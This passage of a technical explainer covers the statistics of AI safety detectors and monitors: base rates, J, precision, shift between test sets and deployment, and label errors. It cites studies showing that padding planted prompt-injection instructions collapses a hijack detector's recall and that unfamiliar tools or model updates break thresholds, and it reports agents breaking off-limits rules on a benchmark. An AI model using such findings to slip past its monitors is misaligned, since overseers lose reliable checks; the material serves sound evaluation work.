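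A rough range for c is often enough, even if nobody knows its exact value. For the tumour model, clinicians from several countries settled on thresholds between 5%, where a missed cancer is as bad as 19 unnecessary operations, and 40%, where it is as bad as 1.5. The model was better than treating everyone or no one across that whole range. Researchers usually show this with a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold probability.

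The same exercise works for auto mode at a base rate of one in a thousand, taking the published error rates at face value:

| False alarms that are as bad as one miss | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | No classifier |
| 5 to 780 | Full pipeline |
| 780 to 13,900 | First stage alone |
| More than 13,900 | Block every action |

Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 wrongful blocks and someone who thinks it is as bad as 500 would both choose the full pipeline. Their disagreement would affect the choice only if the base rate were higher. At a base rate of one in a hundred, the first stage alone becomes the better choice once a miss is more than about 77 times as bad as a wrongful block.

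## Whether error rates from a test set hold in deployment

The comparison of auto mode's options uses its published error rates without adjustment. This assumes that only the shares of safe and unsafe items change between the test set and the deployment stream, and that the detector's scores keep the same distribution within each class. Recalculating precision for a new base rate requires the same assumption, as does expecting J to stay constant as unsafe outputs become rarer.

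With s for an item's score and t for the threshold, the two error rates are:

T = probability that s ≥ t, given that the item is unsafe

F = probability that s ≥ t, given that the item is safe

The true positive rate and false positive rate don't depend directly on the base rate, but they do depend on which unsafe and safe items the detector receives. If the safe items in deployment are harder to recognize as safe than those in the test set, the false positive rate rises, which lowers J whatever the base rate.

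Machine learning researchers argued over this assumption in 2005. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned that an ROC curve may not predict performance at a new base rate if a class contains subgroups that grow or shrink at different rates, or if an item's features determine its class.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that it is reasonable to assume error rates stay the same when class proportions change, if the class produces the features. An infection, for example, causes fever and coughing. During an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have each symptom at the same rate as before. A test based on those symptoms should keep its error rates.

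Fawcett and Flach accepted that error rates can change when the mix of subgroups within a class changes. In their example of mobile phone fraud, the legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who carry a phone only for emergencies. If one group grows faster than the others, the false positive rate can change even though no customer behaves differently.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

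An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. Because the hijacking causes the suspicious behaviour, one might expect a detector's error rates to carry over well from a test set to deployment. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) tested this in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*.

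They began by auditing eleven published evaluations of detectors that read records of an agent's actions. Where a test set contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of it. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure covering all thresholds, such as an ROC curve. Six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. (The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.)

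Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions in areas such as banking, email and coding. One of their detectors is a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of features such as the session's length and counts of the tools the agent called. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data.

On the test data, this detector had an ROC area of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. With those error rates, its precision would be 0.96 at the highest attack share in the audit and 0.44 at the lowest. It would fall to 0.076 at an attack share of 2%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and to 0.004 at 0.1%.

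These figures still assume fixed error rates, and the safe sessions in the test set were a particular mixture. About 27% were hard negatives and the rest were ordinary benign sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. J and the likelihood ratio follow from the published rates:

| Safe sessions used | False positive rate | J | Likelihood ratio | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
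|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign only | 0.118 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 0.117 |
| Test mixture, 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 0.58 | 4.0 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.38 | 2.0 | 0.039 |

J falls from 0.65 to 0.38 and precision falls to a third, even though the detector, its threshold, the attacks and the base rate are the same in every row. If a developer publishes J without describing the safe items, readers cannot tell whether 0.65 reflects a good detector or an easy test.

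Measured error rates also depend on which sessions are labeled safe. AgentDrift includes failed attacks, in which the attacker planted instructions but did not hijack the agent. The detector flagged 21.8% of these. A security team might welcome such alerts, but an evaluator who labels the sessions safe will count them as false alarms.

### Moving to a second benchmark

Abbasi and colleagues then tested their AgentDrift-trained detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. At its original threshold, the logistic regression flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones, so its J fell from 0.58 to 0.001.

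A text classifier did even worse. In the AgentDrift test it had an ROC area of 0.999 and raised no false alarms, but on AgentDojo it flagged nothing. It had probably learned patterns from how the AgentDrift data was generated. For instance, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and only 5% of the attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on AgentDojo, it had an ROC area of 0.996 there, but five fixed attack phrases were enough to separate the classes almost perfectly.

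The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which difference caused the failure, but it does show that a nearly perfect J on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well a detector will perform on another.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Abbasi and colleagues did not train on either benchmark, held up much better. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and asks whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it with two different models:

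| Model used by AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | J | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.626 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.727 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.561 | 0.054 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.845 | 0.320 |

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, recall was almost the same on both benchmarks, but the false positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. Hard negatives may explain part of the gap, since Abbasi and colleagues included them only in the AgentDrift test. The Claude version has a higher J than the Llama version on AgentDojo but a lower one on AgentDrift.

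The AgentDrift comparison may favour Llama because a Llama 3.3 model wrote the sessions. The AgentDojo result is uncertain because its benign pool has only 392 sessions. A false positive rate of 3.8% therefore means about 15 false positives, and the 95% interval for the resulting precision runs from 0.20 to 0.59.

### Unfamiliar tools and harder cases

Companies keep giving their agents new tools. To isolate the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of a growing share of the tools from their detectors and changed nothing else in the test sessions. With all the names hidden, the logistic regression's false positive rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657. At that rate, even a detector that catches every attack has a J of only 0.343 and, at a 2% attack rate, a precision of about 3%.

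The increase came from how the detector handles sessions with no familiar tools. Every training session contained some, so a session with none produces an input that was absent from training. The fitted weights turn that input into a constant that pushes the score of every such session towards "attack". The false positive rate of a more complex detector, a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, rose from 0.045 to 0.737.

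The neural network had ranked sessions better than the other detector, but it did worse when about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by randomly hiding 20% of the tool names during training. The retrained network's false positive rate stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 however many names they hid. Developers can therefore avoid part of the damage if they anticipate the problem before training.

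Attackers can also change the inputs. The simpler detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, which an attacker can control. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the logistic regression's recall dropped from 0.771 to 0.033. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have hijacked the agent.

Cases in deployment may be harder to judge than those in the test set. Anthropic published a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 31.9% and 70.3% for the same classifier on deliberately ambiguous tasks, which puts J slightly below zero.

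A test can also be harder than ordinary use. The safety company Apollo Research built synthetic attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode, and after improvements the classifier missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

When a detector blocks an action, it changes what the agent does next, so later actions differ from those in a session recorded without blocks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that such recordings may not be enough to work out the balance between wrongful blocks and misses once a detector is in place. In that case, developers also need to know how the agent responds to being blocked, which they can learn, for instance, from sessions run with the detector switched on.

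### Updates to the monitored model

Error rates can change even if users send the same prompts. A probe reads a model's internal activations, which change when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured the effect of keeping the old probe and threshold after an update.

Researchers trained probes to recognize harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. Then they replaced the model with a related public version and ran the same prompts again. Across 18 combinations of replacement model and dataset, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between half and double its original value in the other seven.

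The two most extreme cases both involve Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. In one, the original base model gave way to a version trained to follow instructions. In the other, version 0.2 of the instruction-following model replaced version 0.1. J and precision follow from the measured rates:

| | Base model | Instruction-following version | Instruct v0.1 | Instruct v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
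| Recall | 0.396 | 0.791 | 0.738 | 0.365 |
| False positive rate | 1.01% | 15.12% | about 1% | about 0.055% |
| J | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Precision at a base rate of 0.1% | 3.8% | 0.5% | about 7% | about 40% |

After the base model's update, false alarms became 15 times as common, yet J rose from 0.39 to 0.64 because recall doubled. A developer who tracked only J would have recorded an improvement while reviewers had many more false alarms to check. After the other update, J halved and precision rose. The area under the ROC curve barely changed in either case.

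The ROC area doesn't reveal these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above benign ones as often as before, but many benign prompts now exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explained most of the degradation. In 90.5% of the 63 cases in the second half of their study, the change in the false positive rate calculated from the mean and spread was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change.

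The overall failure rate, 11 of 18, probably overstates the risk of a routine update. Eight of the failures came from the nine combinations in the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into one that follows instructions. In the second half, which covered later training steps and new releases of instruction-following models, the false positive rate doubled or halved in three of nine combinations. Shire and Kim caution that the two halves also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. Even a failure rate of one in three is high enough that the threshold needs checking after every update.

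### When the base rate and the error rates change together

In the examples so far, something other than the base rate changed the error rates. Whatever made unsafe outputs rarer can also change the error rates, especially when an item's features determine its class. Many content rules determine class this way. For example, messages range from friendly to threatening, and a policy sets a cutoff somewhere on that scale.

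Suppose harmfulness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every output above 2 is unsafe. A detector measures harmfulness with a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it flags readings above 2. The developer tests it on outputs with an average harmfulness of 2, then uses it on a stream with an average of −1.

| | Test set | Deployment stream |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 0.135% |
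| Recall | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| False positive rate | 14.8% | 0.27% |
| J | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Precision | 85% | 25% |

In the stream, most safe outputs are far below the line between safe and unsafe, so the detector rarely flags them. The few unsafe outputs are mostly just above it, where they are easy to miss. J barely changes because recall and the false positive rate fall by similar amounts. But a developer who calculated precision from the test set's error rates and the new base rate would expect 0.8%, about a thirtieth of the true figure. A nearly constant J therefore does not prove that the error rates have stayed the same.

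Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models it in the same way, by shifting the average of a trait while keeping the dividing line between healthy and ill fixed. Likelihood ratios changed tenfold in that model. In practice, a test developed on hospital patients with a suspected disease will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity when family doctors use it for screening.

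The best evidence that this happens comes from Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*. They analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses, each of which pools studies on one question. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into four groups by the share of patients who had the disease. The odds that a test correctly identified a sick patient were 1.47 times as high in the group where the disease was most common as in the group where it was rarest. The odds that a test correctly cleared a healthy patient were 0.47 times as high.

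If a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% where the disease is rarest, those ratios imply a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% where it is most common. The false positive rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. J falls only from 0.70 to 0.66, but the likelihood ratio falls from 8.0 to 4.5.

Individual tests can vary much more. Murad and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity sometimes changed by as much as 40 percentage points. That analysis also found lower specificity where disease was more common, but no consistent pattern for sensitivity.

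This evidence doesn't contradict the algebra behind J. If a developer adds more safe outputs from the same source to a test set, the error rates should stay the same. The medical evidence concerns populations with different natural base rates, which usually differ in other ways too. Murad and colleagues left out studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately, because the researchers in those studies set the share of sick people themselves. Murad and colleagues suggest that disease severity explains part of the association, though differences in thresholds or in the accuracy of the reference diagnosis may also contribute.

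If detectors follow the medical pattern, recall and the false positive rate will both be lower in ordinary traffic than on a test set with many unsafe and borderline outputs. That pattern is not a reliable guide, however, because unfamiliar tools and most of the damaging model updates raised the false positive rate.

### What carries over, and what local traffic can show

Error rates for narrow groups of items are more likely to carry over than one rate for a whole test set. If h is the share of hard negatives among the safe sessions in a company's own traffic, the false positive rate of the logistic regression that Abbasi and colleagues tested should be:

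F = 0.118 × (1 − h) + 0.387 × h

If h is 1%, the false positive rate is 0.121, J is 0.65, and precision is 0.115 at a 2% attack rate. The calculation corrects for a different mixture of groups, but not for new tools or a new kind of attack. It requires an estimate of h and a test report that lists error rates by group.

A detector can still rank unsafe outputs above safe ones after its threshold stops working, as happened in the Mistral updates. The developer can then keep the detector and move the threshold. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift lost the ranking as well as the threshold on AgentDojo, so no threshold would have made them useful there.

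The cheapest local check is the flag rate, which needs no labels. When unsafe outputs are rare, nearly everything a detector handles is safe, so the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. Since recall must be between 0 and 1, the false positive rate lies between these limits:

(flag rate − π) ÷ (1 − π) and flag rate ÷ (1 − π)

If the flag rate is 1.09% and the base rate (π) is 0.1%, the false positive rate must be between 0.99% and 1.09%. Comparing expected and actual flag rates would easily have exposed the problem with unfamiliar tools. At a 2% attack rate, the logistic regression should flag about 204 of every 1,000 sessions, but with every tool name hidden, it would flag at least 644.

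The flag rate is a poor measure of recall. If the example detector introduced at the start stopped catching unsafe outputs, its flag rate would drop only from 1.09% to 1.00%. A fall in the false positive rate from 1% to 0.91% would have the same effect. Reviewers can measure precision by checking the flagged outputs, but they won't know how many unsafe outputs the detector missed. To estimate that, the team needs labels for some unflagged outputs, or known unsafe examples to run through the detector.

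After a model update, a developer can rescore a stored set of benign prompts and reset the threshold. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each of the nine combinations in the first half of their study, and the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. In the case where the rate had risen to 15%, recall at the new threshold was 0.351, slightly below the 0.396 before the update. Stored prompts don't reflect changes in what users ask for, so the developer also needs recent traffic.

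Resetting a threshold on recent traffic is risky because that traffic may include harmful prompts. One method keeps the flag rate constant, so a detector that flagged the top 2% of scores before an update still flags the top 2% afterwards. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic in the meantime, they push the threshold up and make the detector less sensitive. In that case, recall on one of Shire and Kim's datasets fell from 0.37–0.42 before the update to 0.21–0.23 after it.

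A supposedly benign reference set needs protection from contamination by harmful prompts. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset threshold rose above every benign score, and the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

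## Measuring a detector when labelled unsafe outputs are few

Checking a detector on real traffic requires labelled outputs, but a random sample contains few unsafe ones. At a base rate of one in a thousand, reviewers who label 10,000 outputs will find about 10 that are unsafe. Rarer failures require much larger samples. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) calculates that using random sampling to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 10 million runs of the model.

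If a detector catches nine of ten unsafe outputs, its measured recall is 0.90, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 0.60. The interval narrows slowly as the number of unsafe outputs grows:

| Unsafe outputs | Catches | 95% interval for recall | Random outputs to label at a base rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.79 to 0.96 | 50,000 |
| 500 | 450 | 0.87 to 0.92 | 500,000 |

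These are Wilson intervals, a standard method that keeps both limits between 0 and 1. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would put the upper limit for nine catches in ten at 1.09. *%diag_test*, a paper on software for evaluating medical tests, warns that the simple formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1. Tests of safety detectors often meet both conditions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of language-model evaluations, says the theory behind the formula doesn't cover F-scores, because an F-score isn't a simple average over items.

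Medical researchers usually work out the sample size before they collect any data. According to *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a study of a test for an enzyme deficiency needs 158 affected people to measure a recall of about 0.9 with an interval 10 percentage points wide. If 10% of the population has the deficiency, the study needs to test 1,580 people. By the same calculation, if 0.1% of a model's outputs are unsafe, measuring a detector's recall this precisely takes 158,000 labelled outputs.

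### J needs unsafe items and precision needs safe ones

J is recall minus the false positive rate, and the two rates come from separate groups of items, so their variances add. With n_u unsafe and n_s safe items:

variance of J = T(1 − T) ÷ n_u + F(1 − F) ÷ n_s

With 50 unsafe and 1,000 safe items, the example detector's recall of 0.90 contributes 0.0018 to the variance of J, and its false positive rate of 0.01 contributes 0.00001. Nearly all the uncertainty in J therefore comes from the 50 unsafe items.

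Shan (2015), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, builds an interval for J from the Wilson limits of recall and the false positive rate. The lower limit is J minus the square root of the sum of two squared distances, one from recall down to its lower limit and the other from the false positive rate up to its upper limit. The upper limit is J plus the same calculation using the distances from recall up to its upper limit and from the false positive rate down to its lower limit. For the 50 unsafe and 1,000 safe items, J is 0.89 with an interval from 0.78 to 0.95.

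The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters most when the detector is good and the sample is small. Shan simulated studies with 20 healthy and 20 sick people and a true J of 0.9. An existing bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data many times, produced 95% intervals that almost never contained the true value. Shan's intervals contained it more than 99% of the time, but were over twice as wide.

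Precision at a low base rate depends on a false positive rate that may be too small to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on n safe items, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3 ÷ n. For a recall of 0.90 and a base rate of 0.1%, that gives:

| Safe items tested, with no false alarms | Upper bound on F | Lowest plausible precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.23 |
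| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.97 |

Even if a detector flags none of 1,000 safe test items, more than three quarters of its alerts in use could therefore still be false. J would be at least 0.897 in every row.

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a safety filter that caught 363 of 369 violations and wrongly flagged one of 238 benign items, for an F1 of 99%. The measured false positive rate is 0.42%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.07% to 2.3%. If one in a thousand items is a violation, the filter's precision could be from about 4% to 57%, even if its recall is exactly as measured.

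### Enriched test sets

Developers can avoid labelling hundreds of thousands of random outputs by collecting the two classes separately. The result is an enriched test set, in which unsafe items are much more common than in the stream. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect unsafe outputs from wherever they can be found, such as user reports or adversarial tests.
2. Draw safe outputs at random from the stream.
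3. Run the detector on both groups and calculate recall and the false positive rate.
4. Recalculate precision and F1 at the stream's base rate with the formulas given earlier.

Suppose the developers collect 500 unsafe and 10,000 safe outputs, and the example detector flags 450 of the unsafe ones and 100 of the safe ones. On this test set, precision is 0.82 and F1 is 0.86. At the stream's base rate of 0.1%, precision is only 0.083 and F1 is 0.15.

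The recalculated precision also needs an interval. Precision depends on the likelihood ratio, T ÷ F, and the uncertainty in its logarithm is approximately:

variance of ln(T ÷ F) = (1 − T) ÷ catches + (1 − F) ÷ false alarms

Here the two terms are 0.0002 and 0.0099, which gives a 95% interval for precision of 0.069 to 0.099. Doubling the number of unsafe outputs would hardly narrow the interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only 100 false alarms.

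The best way to divide a fixed number of labels between safe and unsafe outputs therefore depends on the score. For this detector, the most precise estimate of J comes from labelling about three unsafe outputs for every safe one, while the best estimate of precision comes from about 30 safe outputs for every unsafe one.

Safe outputs, at least, are easy to find. In 100,000 random outputs, the example detector would flag about 1,090, and reviewers need to read only those to count the false alarms. They can treat the unflagged outputs as safe, because only about 10 of them would be unsafe, too few to affect the false positive rate.

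Unsafe outputs are harder to sample well than safe ones. If developers take them only from outputs the detector flagged, measured recall will be 100% no matter how many unsafe outputs the detector misses. Outputs from adversarial tests avoid that problem, but they may be easier or harder to catch than the unsafe outputs in the stream the detector monitors.

### Looking for misses among unflagged outputs

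Measuring recall in the stream requires finding unsafe outputs that the detector let through. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) study this problem for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define accuracy.

Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter and ran it on about 1.7 million comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter had an accuracy of nearly 95% but found only 33% of the toxic comments. A platform could therefore comply with the law by publishing the accuracy figure while leaving two-thirds of the toxic comments up.

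To estimate the filter's recall, reviewers must label a sample of the comments it left up. In this dataset 4.1% of those were toxic, so a random sample of about 2,200 would estimate that share to within 20% of its true value. In the running example, only 100 of 989,110 unflagged outputs are unsafe, or about one in 9,900. The same calculation gives a sample of about 950,000, nearly the entire stream.

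A second classifier can reduce the amount of labelling needed. Wei and colleagues used one to score the unflagged comments, sorted them into bands by score and labelled a small pilot sample from each band. They then labelled more comments from the bands where extra labels would reduce the uncertainty most. To combine the results, they weighted each band by its share of all unflagged comments. The best versions reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still decide which comments are toxic.

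*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a similar method for finding paragraphs about wages in records of interviews with firms. Sampling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands gave a standard error of 0.014 for recall, compared with 0.034 for random sampling.

Score bands help less when some misses look harmless to the second classifier. Suppose that in the running example it places 80 of the 100 misses among its 10,000 riskiest unflagged outputs, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 979,110. Reviewers label 2,000 outputs from each group. In the risky group they find about 16 misses, and since each labelled output represents five, they correctly estimate about 80. In the other group they find no misses 96% of the time, and then estimate recall at 900 ÷ 980, or 0.92, when it is actually 0.90.

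That is close to the true value of 0.90, but the evidence for it is weak. Finding no misses in 2,000 outputs is compatible with a miss rate of 0.15%, which would mean almost 1,500 misses in the low-risk group and a recall of only 0.37. If the reviewers found one miss there, it would stand for about 490 outputs and lower the estimated recall to 0.61. Skipping the low-risk group would avoid these jumps in the estimate, but the reviewers would have to assume that the second classifier doesn't overlook any kind of unsafe output.

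### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses risk scores and a language model to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. The content comes from users instead of an AI model, but the rates are similarly low. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had run daily for over a year.

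Each item's chance of entering the sample is proportional to:

views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's safety models and affects only which items enter the sample. The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. An item five times as likely to enter the sample as another counts one-fifth as much, so favouring risky items doesn't inflate the estimate.

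In three policy areas, using the risk score increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in each area, which is enough to detect relative changes of about 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

In simulations, worse risk scores made the intervals up to 63% wider but left the estimates almost unbiased. Raising the risk score to the fourth power, which favours risky items more strongly, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, because a few unlikely selections received very large weights.

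Weighting corrects for how the system chose the items, but not for mistakes in the labels. At a base rate of 0.1%, a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.1% produces a measured rate of 0.19%, and about half of the violations it reports are false. If its recall were only 0.50, the measured rate would still be too high, at 0.15%, because false positives add more to the rate than missing half the violations removes. Pinterest therefore tunes the judge's instructions for the lowest false positive rate that still gives acceptable recall.

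Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single human reviewer, using labels agreed by experts. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's J was 0.7 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, and GPT-5.4's was 5.3 points lower. But GPT-5.4's false positive rate was 2.7 points lower than the reviewer's, while Gemini's was 3.3 points higher. GPT-5.4 would probably be the better judge for measuring a rare violation, despite its lower J.

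### Correcting the measured rate

If a judge's error rates are known, anyone can work back from the measured rate, y, to the true base rate. The measured rate is F + J·π, as in the earlier comparison of judges, so subtracting F and dividing by J gives:

π = (y − F) ÷ J

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening. With the example detector as the judge, the measured rate is 1.089%, and the correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that the correction fails when J is zero, because the judge then flags safe and unsafe items equally often and its flags contain no information about the base rate.

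In practice, the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when people have labelled n_u unsafe and n_s safe items to measure T and F. With n outputs in the main sample, it is approximately:

[y(1 − y) ÷ n + π²·T(1 − T) ÷ n_u + (1 − π)²·F(1 − F) ÷ n_s] ÷ J²

The whole expression is divided by J², so halving J doubles the width of the interval if nothing else changes. When unsafe outputs are rare, π² makes the middle term tiny, and the false positive rate matters far more than recall. Suppose the example judge labels a million outputs, and people have labelled 500 unsafe and 10,000 safe items to measure its error rates. The corrected rate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from −0.12% to 0.32%. The interval includes zero, so even a million outputs are not enough to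 show that any are unsafe, because the developers don't know the false positive rate precisely enough.

Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample of each class, then dividing the remaining labels between the classes to make the interval as short as possible. For the example judge at this base rate, that means labelling about 330 safe items for every unsafe one.

A low J is a more serious problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two language models judged other models' answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, its J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the true J could be zero. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the measured rate by 11. The same judge had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from Qwen 2.5 7B.

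That difference matters if developers measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. In Fiedler's simulations, reusing them sometimes produced a larger error than using the uncorrected rates. In the exam data, it could reverse which of two models appeared better. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoids the bias but requires more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this with 48 labelled items for each of two test conditions, and the interval for the corrected difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points.

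### Negative rates and silent judges

The correction gives a negative rate whenever the measured rate is below the judge's estimated false positive rate. *ScopeBench* (2026) includes a real case. The benchmark gives AI agents computer security tasks and tells them which systems are off limits. A script caught agents that completed a task by breaking the rules, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 331 of the other 1,213 attempts.

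To measure the judge's error rates, an expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged attempts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged attempts and none of the unflagged ones. The judge had therefore flagged 14 of the 64 safe attempts in the sample, or 22%. But half of the sample was flagged, compared with only 27% of all attempts. Reweighting the sample to match that share gives a false positive rate of 9.5%.

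The judge flagged 22.7% of the reviewed attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, which the correction reduces to 14.6%. For Trinity Large Thinking, it flagged 9.3%, slightly less than the judge's estimated false positive rate of 9.5%. The corrected rate is therefore −0.2%, which the researchers replaced with zero. That zero doesn't show that the model never broke the rules, because the judge may raise fewer false alarms on this model than on the others, and the 9.5% estimate is uncertain.

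Replacing negative corrected rates with zero is common and harmless for a single published figure, but a team that averages the rates over many weeks should keep the negative values. If the true rate is close to zero, the estimates will fall on both sides of it by chance, and replacing the negative ones with zero makes the average too high.

The judge's measured recall of 100% is also uncertain. If an expert finds no violations in 50 unflagged attempts, up to about 6% of all unflagged attempts could still contain one. At 6%, the judge would have missed about 50 violations, and its recall would be about 0.82.

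No correction can help if the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or negative whatever the error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the check reported no failures, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 recurring defects. Only labels from another source could have revealed those defects.

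Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the correction when the judge's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias could be mistaken for a real trend. Leaving the rate uncorrected is sensible for tracking changes, because the correction adds uncertainty. It would not suit the example judge, whose measured rate is almost eleven times the true rate.

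### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations treat human labels as correct. Suppose a share c of the items that reviewers labelled safe are actually unsafe, and a share d of those they labelled unsafe are actually safe. If these mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, the measured rates are:

measured F = F + c·J

measured T = T − d·J

measured J = J × (1 − c − d)

The stricter version of the example detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01%. If someone tests it on random outputs from the stream and assumes they are all safe, c is 0.1% and the measured false positive rate is 0.1%, ten times the true one. Precision at a base rate of 0.1% appears to be 0.47 instead of 0.90, while J falls only from 0.900 to 0.899. Most of the supposed false alarms are unsafe outputs that the detector caught, so reviewers should read every flagged item in a supposedly safe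 set.

The opposite mistake, labelling safe outputs as unsafe, lowers measured recall. If reviewers label a million random outputs and wrongly mark 0.1% of the safe ones as unsafe, about half of the outputs they mark unsafe will be safe. Measured recall will be 0.45, and J will fall with it. Using another detector's flags as labels can be much worse. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) warns that the share of wrong labels in such a dataset depends on the base rate. If the flags came from the original example detector at a base rate of one in a thousand, eleven in twelve would be wrong.

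Real labelling mistakes tend to cluster in difficult cases, so these formulas are only a rough guide. When five people labelled 100 *ScopeBench* attempts, they all agreed on 68. Eight of the judge's nine false positives were on attempts that one or two of the five had also marked as violations. In *Catching One in Five*, two people independently checked the same 80 exchanges with the ordering agent. One found 15 defects and the other found 9. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed.

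*GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its safety classifier's apparent false positives were prompts that the benchmark had arguably mislabelled as safe, and concludes that the true false positive rate is lower than the measured one. That may well be right, but rechecking only the disagreements favours the detector, because reviewers can correct labels that counted against it but never see cases where it and the original label were both wrong. A fairer check also includes a random sample of cases where the two agreed.

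Using several reviewers for each item also helps. At Pinterest, the majority vote of three reviewers had a J 4 to 5 percentage points higher than a single reviewer's and a false positive rate 1.3 to 1.9 points lower.

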